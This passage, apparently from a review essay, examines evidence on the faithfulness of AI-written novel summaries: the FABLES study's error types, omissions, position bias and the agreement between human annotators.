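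A model's high average didn't mean its summaries were free of errors. Only four of the 130 summaries had nothing but faithful claims (the paper gives five in one place), and none of the four was by Opus. Two were by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the second-worst model on average, which may have been helped by vagueness. One of its claims about *Divine Rivals* is that Iris faces personal challenges while navigating her complicated relationship with Roman, which would be true of the heroine of almost any romance. A claim like this counts for as much as one about who survives the war. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own scoring, but point out that people differ on which details matter most.

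### Human ratings since 2024

The FABLES ranking covers models from early 2024, so we can't use it to judge how accurate current ones are. The studies of newer models by Hicke and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues used models to do the comparing, and Fu and colleagues say that checks by human experts would be useful.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five models available in early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on several kinds of text. For one of these, a set of Chinese web novels, native speakers rated 300 samples. Three people scored each summary from 1 to 5 for faithfulness without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. In a subset of 24 samples, the human-written summaries scored 0.34 points higher than the average for the models.

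Those human summaries came from *CNNSum* (2024), whose annotators chose the key events from chapter synopses written by commercial models and rewrote them in their own words. Liu and colleagues also had people write new summaries of the 24 samples without any AI tools, and the gap grew slightly, to 0.38. So the models' help with the original summaries doesn't explain the human advantage.

This is good evidence that models in 2026 were still less faithful than careful people when summarising long fiction. But the judges were crowd workers scoring whole summaries, an approach that Krishna and colleagues found less consistent. Their scores also can't be converted into a share of faithful claims, so they don't show whether the newer models would beat Claude 3 Opus's 90.9% in FABLES.

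## False claims and how much of the book it takes to refute them

The FABLES readers labelled 248 claims as unfaithful. Kim and colleagues went back over these to see what they were about and what it took to refute them. They left out 42 that needed more explanation from the readers and analysed the other 205. (That makes 247, so the paper's two counts differ by one.)

The results bear on whether the method needs people who have already read the book. If a sentence in the novel contradicts a false claim, anyone with an electronic copy has a fair chance of finding that sentence by searching. If no single sentence shows that the claim is wrong, having read the book should help a great deal.

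### What the false claims were about

Kim and colleagues sorted the claims into five types. The last two columns of the table show how often readers could refute each type in one step and how often they needed indirect reasoning. The remaining claims in each row needed a subjective judgement or information from outside the book.

| Type of claim | What it covers | Share of labels | One step | Indirect |
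|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Relationships, traits, the condition of a person or place | 38.6% | 39.4% | 48.8% |
| Event | Something a character does or that happens to them | 31.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Cause and effect | Motives, goals, causes, consequences | 11.2% | 30.6% | 61.1% |
| High-level | Themes, setting, the way the story is told | 11.2% | 16.7% | 55.6% |
| Introspection | Thoughts, feelings, opinions | 7.5% | 42.3% | 50.0% |

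One false claim about a state, from a summary of Tess Gerritsen's thriller *The Spy Coast*, was that Phillip Hardwicke, a businessman believed dead, turns out to be alive. In the book, the person who turns out to be alive is Bella Hardwicke. In R.F. Kuang's novel *Yellowface*, a writer named June takes a manuscript by her dead friend Athena. A false claim about an event in that book was that Athena's mother finds out and confronts June, which she never does. A false claim about cause and effect was that Jade, in *She Is a Haunting*, becomes curious about the house because she discovers a love story, when the cause is actually a dream. A claim about introspection was that June admires Athena when they meet at a literary event, but the reader found no evidence for this anywhere in *Yellowface*.

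A claim could get more than one label. For example, "Maggie reunites with her old friends and fellow retired spies" describes both an event and a relationship. According to the reader, she does not reunite with these people. The percentages are shares of the roughly 320 labels given to the 205 claims. About three in five claims involved a state, and about half involved an event.

*LongNovel* sorts errors differently, into eight types: reversed logic, invented events, and wrong entities, numbers, relations, events, times and causes. Unlike FABLES, which spreads pure inventions across its types, it gives them their own category, but it has none for theme or narration. *LongNovel* had models plant many of the errors in its test set and kept the types roughly balanced, so the test set can't show which errors are common. Five models made the errors in FABLES without being asked to, so its percentages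 reflect how often those models made each type.

### How the readers knew

Kim and colleagues also sorted the claims by the reasoning needed to reject them. *Direct* reasoning takes one step. One claim about *The Spy Coast* was that Maggie had a brief affair with a doctor named Danny in Bangkok. The book says they are married, which is enough to reject the claim.

*Indirect* reasoning takes more than one step. One claim about Emma Cline's *The Guest* was that Alex, the young woman the book follows, and Jack "bond over their shared experiences". The reader answered that they have none. Jack comes from a wealthy home. The book includes little about Alex's background, but enough to show that she doesn't live a pampered life like his. The reader had to compare the two characters to see that the claim was false.

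*Subjective* reasoning depends on judgement. In GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of *Divine Rivals*, Forest is torn between protecting his sister Iris and confronting his past actions. The reader didn't think he made any real effort to confront them, but another reader could disagree. The last type needs *outside information*, as with the claim that *Wildfire* is the first book in its series. A web search could settle this, but rereading the novel wouldn't help.

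Indirect reasoning accounts for 50.2% of the labels, direct for 36.8%, subjective for 7.2% and outside information for 5.7%. The abstract of *FABLES* says that unfaithful claims "generally require indirect reasoning", but the majority is very thin. The percentages fit 105 labels out of 209, so if one of those 105 had been different, the share would have been below half. Including the 42 claims left out would put the indirect share at about 42% if they were all direct and about 59% if they were all indirect.

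The indirect category also combines claims refuted by inference from several facts with claims that, by definition, belong there because a reader found nothing in the book to support them. In a separate count in the same appendix, 50.5% of the readers' reasons contradicted the claim directly, 30.1% contradicted it indirectly, and 19.4% pointed to a lack of support. So about 30 points of the 50.2% seem to be inference and about 20 points missing support. *FABLES* says in its introduction that most unfaithful claims can be refuted only by "multi-hop reasoning", meaning several linked steps, but on these figures about three in ten clearly needed it.

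The mix also varied by model. Of the 12 unfaithful claims by Claude 3 Opus, two-thirds needed only direct reasoning to refute, and readers rejected none for lack of support. For GPT-4 Turbo, readers rejected 40.8% of unfaithful claims for lack of support. Twelve claims are far too few to establish whether better summarisers make errors that are easier to look up.

### Facts from different parts of the book

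Someone who hadn't read *The Guest* would have trouble checking the claim about Alex and Jack with a keyword search. Searching for "experiences" is unlikely to turn up a relevant passage. Searching for "Jack" would bring up every scene he is in, and they would have to read many of them to learn what kind of home he comes from. They would then have to do the same for Alex, who appears throughout the book.

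Search also works badly when a character goes by two names. One claim from Opus's summary of *Divine Rivals* is that Iris and Roman do not at first realise they are writing to each other. Roman writes to her as Carver, so a search for "Roman" could miss the letters. A searcher who finds them still needs to know that Carver is Roman to check the claim.

Sometimes a search finds the right scene without showing what it means. One claim about the fantasy romance *Viciously Yours* was that Dean stirs up tensions with a palace server called Fawn. Searching for "Fawn" should lead to the encounter, but the reader rejected the claim because the scene only shows a third character, Rennick, being protective of Amelia. It is easier to read the scene that way if you know how Rennick treats Amelia in the rest of the book.

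Kim and colleagues didn't record how far apart the relevant facts were, so we can't tell from their results how much of a book the readers needed. Two steps of reasoning can draw on two chapters or on two sentences in the same paragraph. In a study by Karpinska and colleagues, annotators judged that just under half of the claims readers had written themselves required reasoning over the whole book.

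*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) also looked at this question, using episodes that models invented from characters' lives before the start of 13 novels. Four annotators, working on books they had read several times, judged whether each episode was consistent with the novel. They found 361 of the 795 episodes inconsistent. Only 94 of these contradicted a particular detail. For example, a model had Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, born in London, but in the novel he was born in Cambridge. The other 267 conflicted more broadly with the plot, a character's motives or the style of the book. Overall, 88% of the cases needed evidence from more than one part of the novel.

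The figure for summaries is probably lower, because most claims in a summary are about something that is supposed to be on the page. A backstory covers things the novel doesn't narrate, so there is rarely one sentence to check it against.

### Things that never happen

A search for Anna's confession to her brother couldn't show that she never made one, and the same problem arises with real claims. One claim about *The Spy Coast* was that Maggie is a skilled assassin as well as a former intelligence officer, and the reader replied that nothing in the book really supports this. A search for "assassin" would probably return several passages, because an assassin in the novel murders a character called Gavin in Bangkok, but those passages probably wouldn't show that Maggie isn't one too. A careful searcher would also try "killed", "shot" and "hired", but would learn only that those searches had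 found no support for the claim.

One of the backstories in *PRELUDE* shows the same problem in a much longer book. A model wrote that Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, had secretly studied an ancient Indian medical text that was the basis for his expertise in toxicology. The annotators rejected this partly because Faria never shows any expertise in medicine or toxicology, a claim that covers every scene in which he appears.

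How hard a false claim is to refute depends on what was invented. If Athena's mother is in only a few scenes of *Yellowface*, a searcher could read them all and be fairly confident that she never confronts June. Invented names are even easier to check. GPT-4 Turbo's summary of *Six Scorched Roses*, a fantasy with no modern setting, described an Instagram influencer called Alex and a TikTok creator called Jordan. The model had apparently based them on a brief mention of the author's social media accounts at the end of the book. Searching for "TikTok" would have shown in seconds that they were invented. Search is much less reliable for an invented feeling or action, because a novelist can describe either without using the obvious word.

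Invented material may matter more in summaries by later models. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework* reports that 95% of faithfulness errors in the book-length summaries it studied were "extrinsic", meaning that the model had added plausible content with no basis in the book. The other 5% misrepresented something in the book, mostly a character or a relationship. This figure isn't comparable with the 19.4% in FABLES, because a confrontation that never takes place could count as extrinsic under that scheme, while a FABLES reader might say that the book directly contradicts it. Still, if most errors are now additions, checking a summary increasingly means establishing that something is not in the book.

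### Claims about the whole book

High-level claims are the clearest example of claims that text search can't check, but checking them doesn't always require having already read the book. One summary described a novel as non-linear, with flashbacks and switches between worlds or viewpoints. The reader replied that it is linear and told almost entirely from Aurelia's point of view. Searching for "flashback" wouldn't help, because novelists rarely label flashbacks. But someone could skim the opening of each chapter and get a good idea of who is telling the story and in what order, probably within half an hour.

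Some high-level errors are even simpler to check. One reader corrected a summary by noting that the story is set in Adcova and that Nyaxia is the goddess. Searching the book for either name would confirm this.

Claims about themes are harder to check, because a novel can be about something without naming it. In *RELiC*, Thai, Chang and colleagues (2022) collected 78,000 quotations from literary works, along with the criticism that quoted them. They removed each quotation and tested whether software could find the missing passage from the surrounding analysis. This was difficult for methods that look for similar words or similar meaning, which is roughly how a person searches by hand. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) repeated the task with models that were given the whole book, and even these struggled with subtle literary cues. Each test in both studies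 used a passage that a scholar had chosen to quote, but there may be no such passage for a broad claim in a summary.

### What the quotations could prove

FABLES readers supported their labels with quotations, and Kim and colleagues checked how well these covered the readers' reasons for calling claims unfaithful. In their table, the quotations covered the whole reason in 56.1% of cases and part of it in 34.7%. Another 7.7% had no quotation, and 1.5% had an irrelevant one. The paper's text puts complete coverage at 51.6% and doesn't explain the difference.

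This was often because there was nothing to quote. Readers couldn't find anything that supported or refuted the claim in 56% of the cases with partial coverage and in all the cases with no quotation. Based on the percentages in the table, that is about 27% of all the cases analysed.

Even a quotation that covers the whole reason may not convince someone who hasn't read the book. Kim and colleagues found that the quotations often gave too little context for such a person to decide whether the claim was true. Pronouns were a common obstacle, because the claims refer to people by name but a passage from the middle of a scene may have only "he" and "she". Someone who reads only that "she" married "him" can't tell whether this is about Maggie and Danny. Readers could have fixed this by quoting more, but the quotations for a claim already averaged 195 tokens, or nearly 150 words. Kim and colleagues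 thought that requiring self-contained evidence would have made the work much harder and sometimes impossible.

The readers said that citing evidence for their judgments was the difficult part. One found some sentences so general that 20 or 30 quotations would have fitted, and added, "I could recite the entire book." Another could judge abstract claims "right away" but struggled to document them, such as the claim that a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism", where the theme was more implicit than explicit. A third said that claims about writing style and intent usually rest on the book as a whole, "so an accurate citation would be the whole book".

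These remarks are about true claims as well as false ones, so they don't show that false claims are especially hard to document. But they help explain why anyone rechecking a label needs the novel as well as the published quotations. An automatic checker also did worse with the quotations than with the full text.

### Would a search box have been enough?

FABLES had no comparison group of people who hadn't read the novels and checked the same claims using the text and a search box, so we can't conclude from it that only people who had read the whole book could have caught these errors. The readers had a search box too, and there is no record of how often they relied on it. The 205 claims are all errors that readers caught, so we can't tell from them how many errors readers missed or whether a patient searcher would have found some of those.

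More than a third of the labels were for direct reasoning, and many of those errors look easy to find. One claim was that Alex, in *The Guest*, attends a gathering at Victor's house, but the book states that it is at Helen's. Anyone who searched for "Victor" or "Helen" and read around the results would have a good chance of noticing the error. Having already read the book might only help someone notice it sooner.

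The closest experiment to the missing comparison used much shorter texts. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens and write multiple-choice questions about them. Five other people then tried each question with only 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords. On 49.9% of the questions, most of the five answered incorrectly. When people could read the whole text without a time limit, their majority answer was right on 93.5% of all the questions and on 89.1% of those that most people had got wrong under the time limit.

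That is a large advantage for reading, but the conditions exaggerated it. The writers earned bonuses for questions that searchers would get wrong, and 40 seconds is very little time. FABLES readers averaged more than five minutes per claim. But the average FABLES novel is over 20 times as long as these texts, which makes searching and skimming much harder.

Pang and colleagues also had people rate how much of the text each question required. For the questions that the searchers had failed to answer correctly, 26.1% of the ratings were for a third of the text or more, compared with 21.7% for the easier questions. So a question can be hard to answer by searching even if the answer depends on only a paragraph or two. The same could be true of many indirect claims in FABLES. A searcher might fail to find the relevant passage but be able to check the claim if someone showed them the right page.

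People who have read the text can still miss errors. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three freelancers check 96 summaries of stories that were mostly less than a page long. The freelancers judged every sentence and agreed with each other almost perfectly, but they found errors in only 35 summaries. Three of the researchers then checked the summaries, and another group of freelancers checked them using a list of possible errors suggested by GPT-4. After the researchers removed the false alarms, the number of summaries with known errors rose to 60. In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, says "Her heart was mine," and then cuts out her heart. The first freelancers had accepted a summary in which he dreams of finding love.

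People who know a novel well make similar slips. Yu and colleagues asked three people to judge 100 of the invented backstories for books they were familiar with, and they got 82% right. Most disagreements arose because someone had overlooked information, through tiredness or a lapse of memory.

Prior readers very likely have a real advantage in checking roughly half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed. To refute these, a reader had to combine several facts or know that something was missing from the book, and searching the text in such cases is slow and often inconclusive. About a third of the claims needed only one step, and for those, having read the book probably mainly saves time. Nobody has measured either advantage on these claims.

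Testing how well people can check these claims without having read the books would be fairly cheap. Researchers could mix the 205 unfaithful claims with 205 faithful ones and give them to people who haven't read the books, along with the full text and a search box. Ten minutes per claim would be generous by the standards of FABLES and is about what the PRELUDE annotators needed for a backstory. At that pace, one judgement per claim would take about 68 hours. It would cost around $1,230 at the $18 an hour that FABLES readers earned on average, plus the price of the novels.

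## Omissions, wrong order and misplaced emphasis

A summary can mislead even when every claim in it is true. A test in which non-readers check false claims would miss this problem, because it would cover only errors that the summary states. GPT-4 Turbo's summary of *Divine Rivals* correctly describes Iris exchanging letters with a mysterious figure called Carver and finding comfort in them. It also describes her growing closeness to Roman, but it never mentions that Carver is Roman. Anyone who relied on this summary would think that Carver and Roman were different men.

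Someone who hasn't read the book can look up the claims in a summary but has no reason to search for a scene or character it never mentions. They might learn Carver's identity by luck while checking the claims about him. People who know the book can notice what is missing by comparing the summary with what they remember.

FABLES readers described these faults in a comment at the end of each list of claims. Kim and colleagues sorted the comments by the faults mentioned, leaving out Claude 3 Opus's two failed summaries. The table shows the percentage of each model's summaries with each fault.

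| Model | Any omission | Key event missing | Wrong order | Too much emphasis on minor matters | Affected by front or back matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 52.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 65.4% | 38.5% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.8% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 34.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.6% | 65.4% | 50.0% | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| Mixtral | 65.4% | 38.5% | 61.5% | 46.2% | 34.6% |

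Small differences between models mean little here, because each model has only about 26 summaries. The 52% for Opus isn't a possible share of 24 summaries, so the true count is probably 12 or 13. Still, a model's share of faithful claims poorly predicts what it leaves out. Mixtral was nearly ten points behind GPT-4 on faithful claims, but readers complained of omissions equally often for both.

### Five kinds of omission

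Kim and colleagues divided the omissions into five kinds. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest share of summaries affected among the five models.

| What is missing | Example from a reader's comment | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Alma, Thomas and Marion, the main antagonists of *She Is a Haunting* | 4.2–23.1% |
| Event | Alex sneaks into a club by posing as a boy's nanny in *The Guest* | 33.3–65.4% |
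| Detail | Carver and Roman are the same person in *Divine Rivals* | 16.7–38.5% |
| Relationship | Clover and Amos, the Desert King, are mates in *Viciously Yours* | 8.3–15.4% |
| Theme | Water, pools and beaches recur as metaphors | 3.9–19.2% |

Some of these omissions matter more than others. A summary of *The Guest* that omits Alex's trip to the club is less detailed but not misleading. Leaving out Carver's identity changes what the rest of the summary seems to mean.

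Every summary also has to leave out nearly everything. The average FABLES summary is 594 tokens long, less than half a percent of the length of the average book, so calling something an omission is a judgement about what matters. A complaint about an omission doesn't mean that the summary is bad. One reader described a GPT-4 summary as among the stronger ones but still objected that, like all the other summaries of that book, it neglected the family of a character called Sumner.

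### Can software find what is missing?

Language models have also had trouble noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with parts deleted, and asked them to name the missing parts. They did poorly, although simple rules are enough to solve the task. Checking a summary for omissions is harder, because a model would also have to decide which of the many omissions matter.

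*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in automatic checks of AI-written clinical notes. A verification panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of the suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Unlike a wrong dose, an omission leaves no text in the note for an automatic judge to cite.

One way to find omissions is to list what a summary should contain and check for each item. *BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to extract the relationships between characters, events and ideas in a book and write questions about the important ones. A model then tried to answer the questions from a summary alone. For the best method, a score based on shared words fell from 25.7 for books under 20,000 words to 20.5 for those over 200,000. Every summary had the same 300-token limit and so had to leave out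 more of a longer book, which means the drop doesn't show that the models handled long books worse.

Miyazato and colleagues have not compared their scores with human judgements, and their way of choosing questions could miss important facts. GPT-4o mini rates the importance of each relationship from 1 to 10 in every passage where it appears, and the program adds up the ratings. A friendship that appears in every chapter could therefore score higher than a twist that appears only once.

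*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework* uses 814 questions about 16 novels, spread across the whole of each book, but the model under test sees each question before it writes a summary in response. This tests whether the model can find and report the relevant material, not whether it would include it without being asked.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) replaces one fact in the source with an alternative and measures how far the probability a model assigns to the existing summary falls. A large drop suggests that the summary depends on that fact. Someone has to choose the fact first, and the paper tests the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. None of these methods removes the need to know what is important in the book, and someone who has already read it can supply that knowledge.

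### Events in the wrong order

A summary can present events in the wrong order even when each claim is correct on its own. In Kate Goldbeck's *You, Again*, Josh and Radhya open a pop-up before a run in the city, which is followed by Ari's proposal. A reader pointed out that GPT-4's summary got this order wrong, but also called the summary largely factual.

A patient searcher is more likely to detect events in the wrong order than omissions, since the summary includes the events and the searcher could look up each one in the book and compare their positions. This works less well for a novel with flashbacks, where an event on page 300 may happen before one on page 10. The right order can also be unclear. *Weyward* moves back and forth between three stories, and GPT-4 Turbo's summary covered them one at a time. The reader mentioned this but still thought the summary was good.

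Readers complained about order least often for Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the two models given large chunks of the book, plausibly because a model that processes more of the book at once has fewer separate summaries to combine. But GPT-4 Turbo had order complaints on only about three fewer summaries than GPT-4.

### Too much of the ending

Kim and colleagues report that at least 20% of Opus's summaries (about five) put too much emphasis on the end of the book, compared with 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's (about two). Nearly all the complaints about overemphasis in Opus's summaries therefore seem to concern endings.

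One of those complaints was about *Divine Rivals*. The reader said that Opus's summary dwelt on the last couple of chapters, but also that it was the only summary so far to include anything from the last chapter, which Dacre narrates. The apparent overemphasis may partly be better coverage of a part that other models left out.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the models may have trouble processing long inputs. For GPT-4 Turbo, the way the program split the books could also be responsible. With chunks of 100,000 tokens, the first chunk holds nearly three-quarters of *Divine Rivals* and the second holds the rest. If the model gives the two chunk summaries equal space when it merges them, the last quarter of the novel takes up half the final summary. This explanation fits Opus less well, because its chunks could hold every book except *Fourth Wing*. But Opus's two failed merges involved short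 novels, so it evidently didn't always get a book in one piece.

The evidence from FABLES that large chunks cause this bias is weak. Mixtral and GPT-4 both had small chunks, but readers also complained that a Mixtral summary gave too much space to the last part of a book and that a GPT-4 summary dwelt on an interview printed after the story.

### Acknowledgements, interviews and author biographies

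The interview was part of the back matter, the pages after the story ends. Some books ended with a chunk that was almost all back matter. Kim and colleagues, rather than the readers, judged which summaries the front or back matter had affected, and they found three kinds of damage.

The mildest problem was accurate but irrelevant material. Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals* ends by thanking the author's agents, editors and cover designer. GPT-4's summary of *You, Again* describes a subplot cut from the novel, in which Ari works as a comedian on a cruise ship. Such claims can pass a faithfulness check because the e-book's text supports them. One reader praised a summary for accurately describing an excerpt from another novel, *Wreck the Halls*.

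In other cases, models confused characters with people named outside the story. One reader noted that the book had no "Clair" and that the claims about her were true of a character called Charlie.

The worst case was GPT-4 Turbo's summary of *Six Scorched Roses*, which presented the book as a study of life online. It described an influencer and TikTok creator, a political activist on Twitter, and someone named Taylor who used Facebook for business. The influencer was apparently drawn from a note about the author's social media. The reader said that the summary's claims covered none of the key events.

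Opus was the only model whose successful summaries showed no such damage. Removing these pages before summarising is a simple precaution. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) did this for the 40 novels they tested in *Too Long, Didn't Model*.

### Faults the comments may have missed

The comments are weaker evidence than the labels on individual claims. Readers had to label every claim, but they could write as much or as little as they liked about the summary as a whole. Comments ranged from 6 to 823 tokens, and the shortest can't have listed every omission. Kim and colleagues also recorded only whether a comment mentioned each kind of omission, not how many there were. The true rates could therefore be higher than those in the table. But the instructions asked specifically about major omissions, emphasis and order, which may have encouraged some readers to find something to criticise.

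Readers also judged the list of claims instead of the original prose. Kim and colleagues compared 20 summaries with their claims and found no complaints about omissions, order or accuracy caused by information lost in the conversion. That is reassuring about missing content, but the conversion could still have affected judgments of emphasis. If GPT-4 splits one sentence about a minor character into three claims, that character takes up more of the list than of the summary. Splitting can also remove words such as "meanwhile" or "years earlier", which show that a summary is departing from the order of events on purpose.

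### Position effects in newer models

Later studies suggest that models have improved at covering a whole novel and keeping its events in order, but as of early 2026 they still favoured endings.

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether a summary's accuracy depends on where material appears in the input. They used six collections of news stories, research papers and other documents, and scored the summaries with an automatic checker. On most collections, the models summarized the beginning and end more faithfully than the middle. The researchers designed their measure to disregard how much each summary said about each part, so this finding is separate from the emphasis problem in FABLES.

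In the longest inputs, which averaged about 88,000 words, the bias shifted towards the end. GPT-4o's summaries scored 84.6 out of 100 when the most important documents came last and 62.7 when they came first. For research papers, moving the important sections changed the score by less than two points. Wan and colleagues also found that hierarchical merging made GPT-4o's summaries less faithful than a plain prompt did. If the same holds for novels, FABLES may have understated what its models could do when given more text at once.

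Hamilton and colleagues asked seven models released in 2025 to summarise novels in one sentence per chapter. They compared each result with what the same model wrote when it saw the chapters separately. They conclude in the abstract that none of the models had a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, but GPT-4.1's summary scores held up on longer novels. It scored 0.80 on the shortest and 0.82 on those over 128,000 tokens, where 1 would mean a perfect match. DeepSeek V3 fell from 0.75 to 0.30. All seven did badly when asked where each character was last seen, and GPT-4.1 scored only 0.09 on that task for the longest books. These scores measure consistency, so a model that misread a chapter in the same way both times would still score well.

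The most direct evidence comes from Hicke and colleagues, who matched each sentence in summaries of 150 classic novels to the chapters it described. Human-written Wikipedia summaries skipped 22% of chapters on average. GPT 5.4 skipped 17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, while the smaller models skipped between 29% and 45%. When the models had the full text, only two of the nine, both small, consistently departed further from the book's order than people did.

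The emphasis on endings remained, and it tended to be stronger in larger models. On a scale from 0 (the start of the book) to 1 (the end), sentences in human summaries described parts of the book at an average position of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is about one chapter in a novel of average length, but GPT 5.4's coverage also spiked noticeably in the final part, which the average doesn't show. The bias was worse when models had the full text, so their memories of famous plots don't explain it.

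The model Hicke and colleagues used to match sentences with chapters made a fair number of mistakes (its F1 score was 80 out of 100). Wikipedia also isn't the only reasonable standard for how much space an ending deserves. But FABLES readers had complained about the same tendency two years earlier, in summaries of different books and without comparing them with Wikipedia.

Two other studies looked at position effects outside summarisation. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Kimi K2.5 solved 40% of maths problems placed in the middle of an 8,000-token input. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models tested to within four points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), further training on long texts made a model much better at retrieving facts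 from the middle, so training can reduce at least that weakness. It is less clear whether such training also corrects the emphasis on endings. The results for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may not carry over to the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

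## How far one reader's labels can be trusted

For 24 of the 26 FABLES books, a single reader decided which claims were faithful and what the summaries had left out. If that reader misremembered a scene or read a character in an unusual way, there was no second reader to disagree. To see how much this matters, Kim and colleagues brought in another reader for the other two books and checked whether readers stuck to their own earlier labels.

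### Two readers of the same book

The new reader and the original readers both labelled 115 claims, less than 4% of the full set, and agreed on 105 of them (91.3%). Repeating the check for every book would have cost another $200 to $250 per book, if second readers could be found. Karpinska and colleagues later ran a similar check on six books, and *VeriTrail* has new human verdicts for FABLES+, a set partly rebuilt from FABLES.

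Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Most FABLES claims are faithful, so two people who label at random but usually pick "faithful" will often pick it together. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For each label, chance agreement is the share of claims that one person gave it multiplied by the share that the other person gave it, and the total is the sum over all the labels. Kappa is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. Kim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.621. The chance agreement, c, follows from their two figures:

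0.621 = (0.913 − c) / (1 − c), so c = (0.913 − 0.621) / (1 − 0.621) ≈ 0.77

Two people labelling at random, in the same proportions as the two readers, would have agreed on about 77% of the claims. For that to be true, the readers must have called roughly 87% of the claims faithful, compared with 76.7% in FABLES as a whole. The check therefore covered fewer errors than it would have with 115 typical claims.

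Kim and colleagues call 0.621 "substantial" agreement, the usual name for values from 0.61 to 0.80. But researchers who analyse the content of texts generally want more than 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, according to *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008). The paper also describes choosing a threshold as "little more than a black art".

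The result is statistically significant, but that only rules out random labelling, which was not a concern. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends reporting a confidence interval instead. With 115 claims, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.85, so the true value could be mediocre or good.

### Agreement on the rare claims

The raw percentage is a poor measure of agreement on unfaithful claims, because there are so few of them. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, 95% of items belong to one category. Two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance. The imbalance is even greater for Claude 3 Opus, as readers labelled only 2.1% of its claims unfaithful. Two people who each labelled 2.1% of those claims unfaithful at random would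 agree 96% of the time, almost always because neither had labelled the claim unfaithful.

Kappa is more useful here because, as Artstein and Poesio show, when one label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one person's rare labels that the other person also gave. This suggests that when one FABLES reader found fault with a claim, the other did too about two times in three.

If Kim and colleagues calculated kappa after reducing the four labels to two, "faithful" and everything else, only one split of the 115 claims fits their figures. In that split, both readers accepted 95 claims, both faulted 10, and they disagreed on the other 10, with one reader faulting nine of these and the other faulting one. They would then have agreed on only half of the 20 claims that either of them faulted, and one would have been much stricter than the other. If the kappa covers all four labels, the readers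 may have agreed more often on which claims were faulty, because some of their disagreements could be between "unfaithful" and "partial support".

Other measures give lopsided data higher scores than kappa does. James mentions Gwet's AC1, which researchers sometimes report alongside kappa for this reason, and the split above would score about 0.89 on it. But the higher score wouldn't make the labels more reliable. Artstein and Poesio argue that when nearly everything falls into one category, reliability should be judged by whether people can agree on the rest.

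If a different reader would change 8.7% of the labels in FABLES, about 275 claims would be relabelled, more than the 248 that readers labelled unfaithful. This is a rough estimate from a small and unusually clean sample, but it is a good reason not to rely on any single "unfaithful" label.

The comparison between models is safer because one reader judged all five summaries of a book, so a strict reader would have marked down all five models. This doesn't remove every error, but differences between readers are unlikely to explain a lead as large as Opus's.

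### The same reader twice

To check whether readers labelled claims consistently, Kim and colleagues chose five books at random and compared the first and last of the five summaries each reader had judged. The first summaries contained 127 claims, and 46 of these had a counterpart with the same meaning in the last summary. In *Wildfire*, for example, one claim was that Aurora suffers because of her father's disinterest and her parents' failed marriage, and its counterpart was that she struggles with his lack of attention and affection. Readers gave both claims the same label in all 46 pairs.

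*Consistency is Key* (2023) notes that researchers rarely, if ever, report whether annotators agree with themselves over time. The 46 matching pairs rule out random labelling. Someone labelling at random in the overall FABLES proportions would match their own earlier label only about 61% of the time, and would almost never match all 46. But with a sample this small, readers could be inconsistent on as many as 6% of such pairs.

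The pairs were also probably easy. Two models seldom invent the same thing, so a claim that appears in two summaries is likely to be true, and readers have little reason to waver when a claim is plainly true. Models do sometimes make the same mistake. In one of the short stories that Subbiah and colleagues used for *STORYSUMM*, the narrator speaks at the grave of a mother who was cruel in life, and three models described the conversation as fond or comforting.

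Even perfect consistency wouldn't show that the labels are right. A reader who wrongly remembers Anna confessing to her brother will accept that claim in both the first summary and the last.

### Agreeing and still missing errors

Artstein and Poesio warn that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong, so good agreement can't establish that labels are correct. Three groups checked the *STORYSUMM* summaries and together found 60 unfaithful ones, and their results show how much agreement and correctness can differ.

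| Who judged the summaries | Kappa within the group | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three freelancers, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 0 |
| Three of the researchers, whole summaries, then discussion | 0.27 | 43 | 0 |
| Three other freelancers, whole summaries, with possible errors suggested by GPT-4 | 0.23 | 50 | 15 |

The group with by far the highest agreement found the fewest errors. The researchers found more, but before discussing the summaries they had all chosen the same label for only 46% of them. The kappas, which use a version of the statistic for more than two people, aren't strictly comparable because people agree more easily about a sentence than about a whole summary. The two zeros in the last column also result from the study design, because Subbiah and colleagues accepted every error that the first two groups reported.

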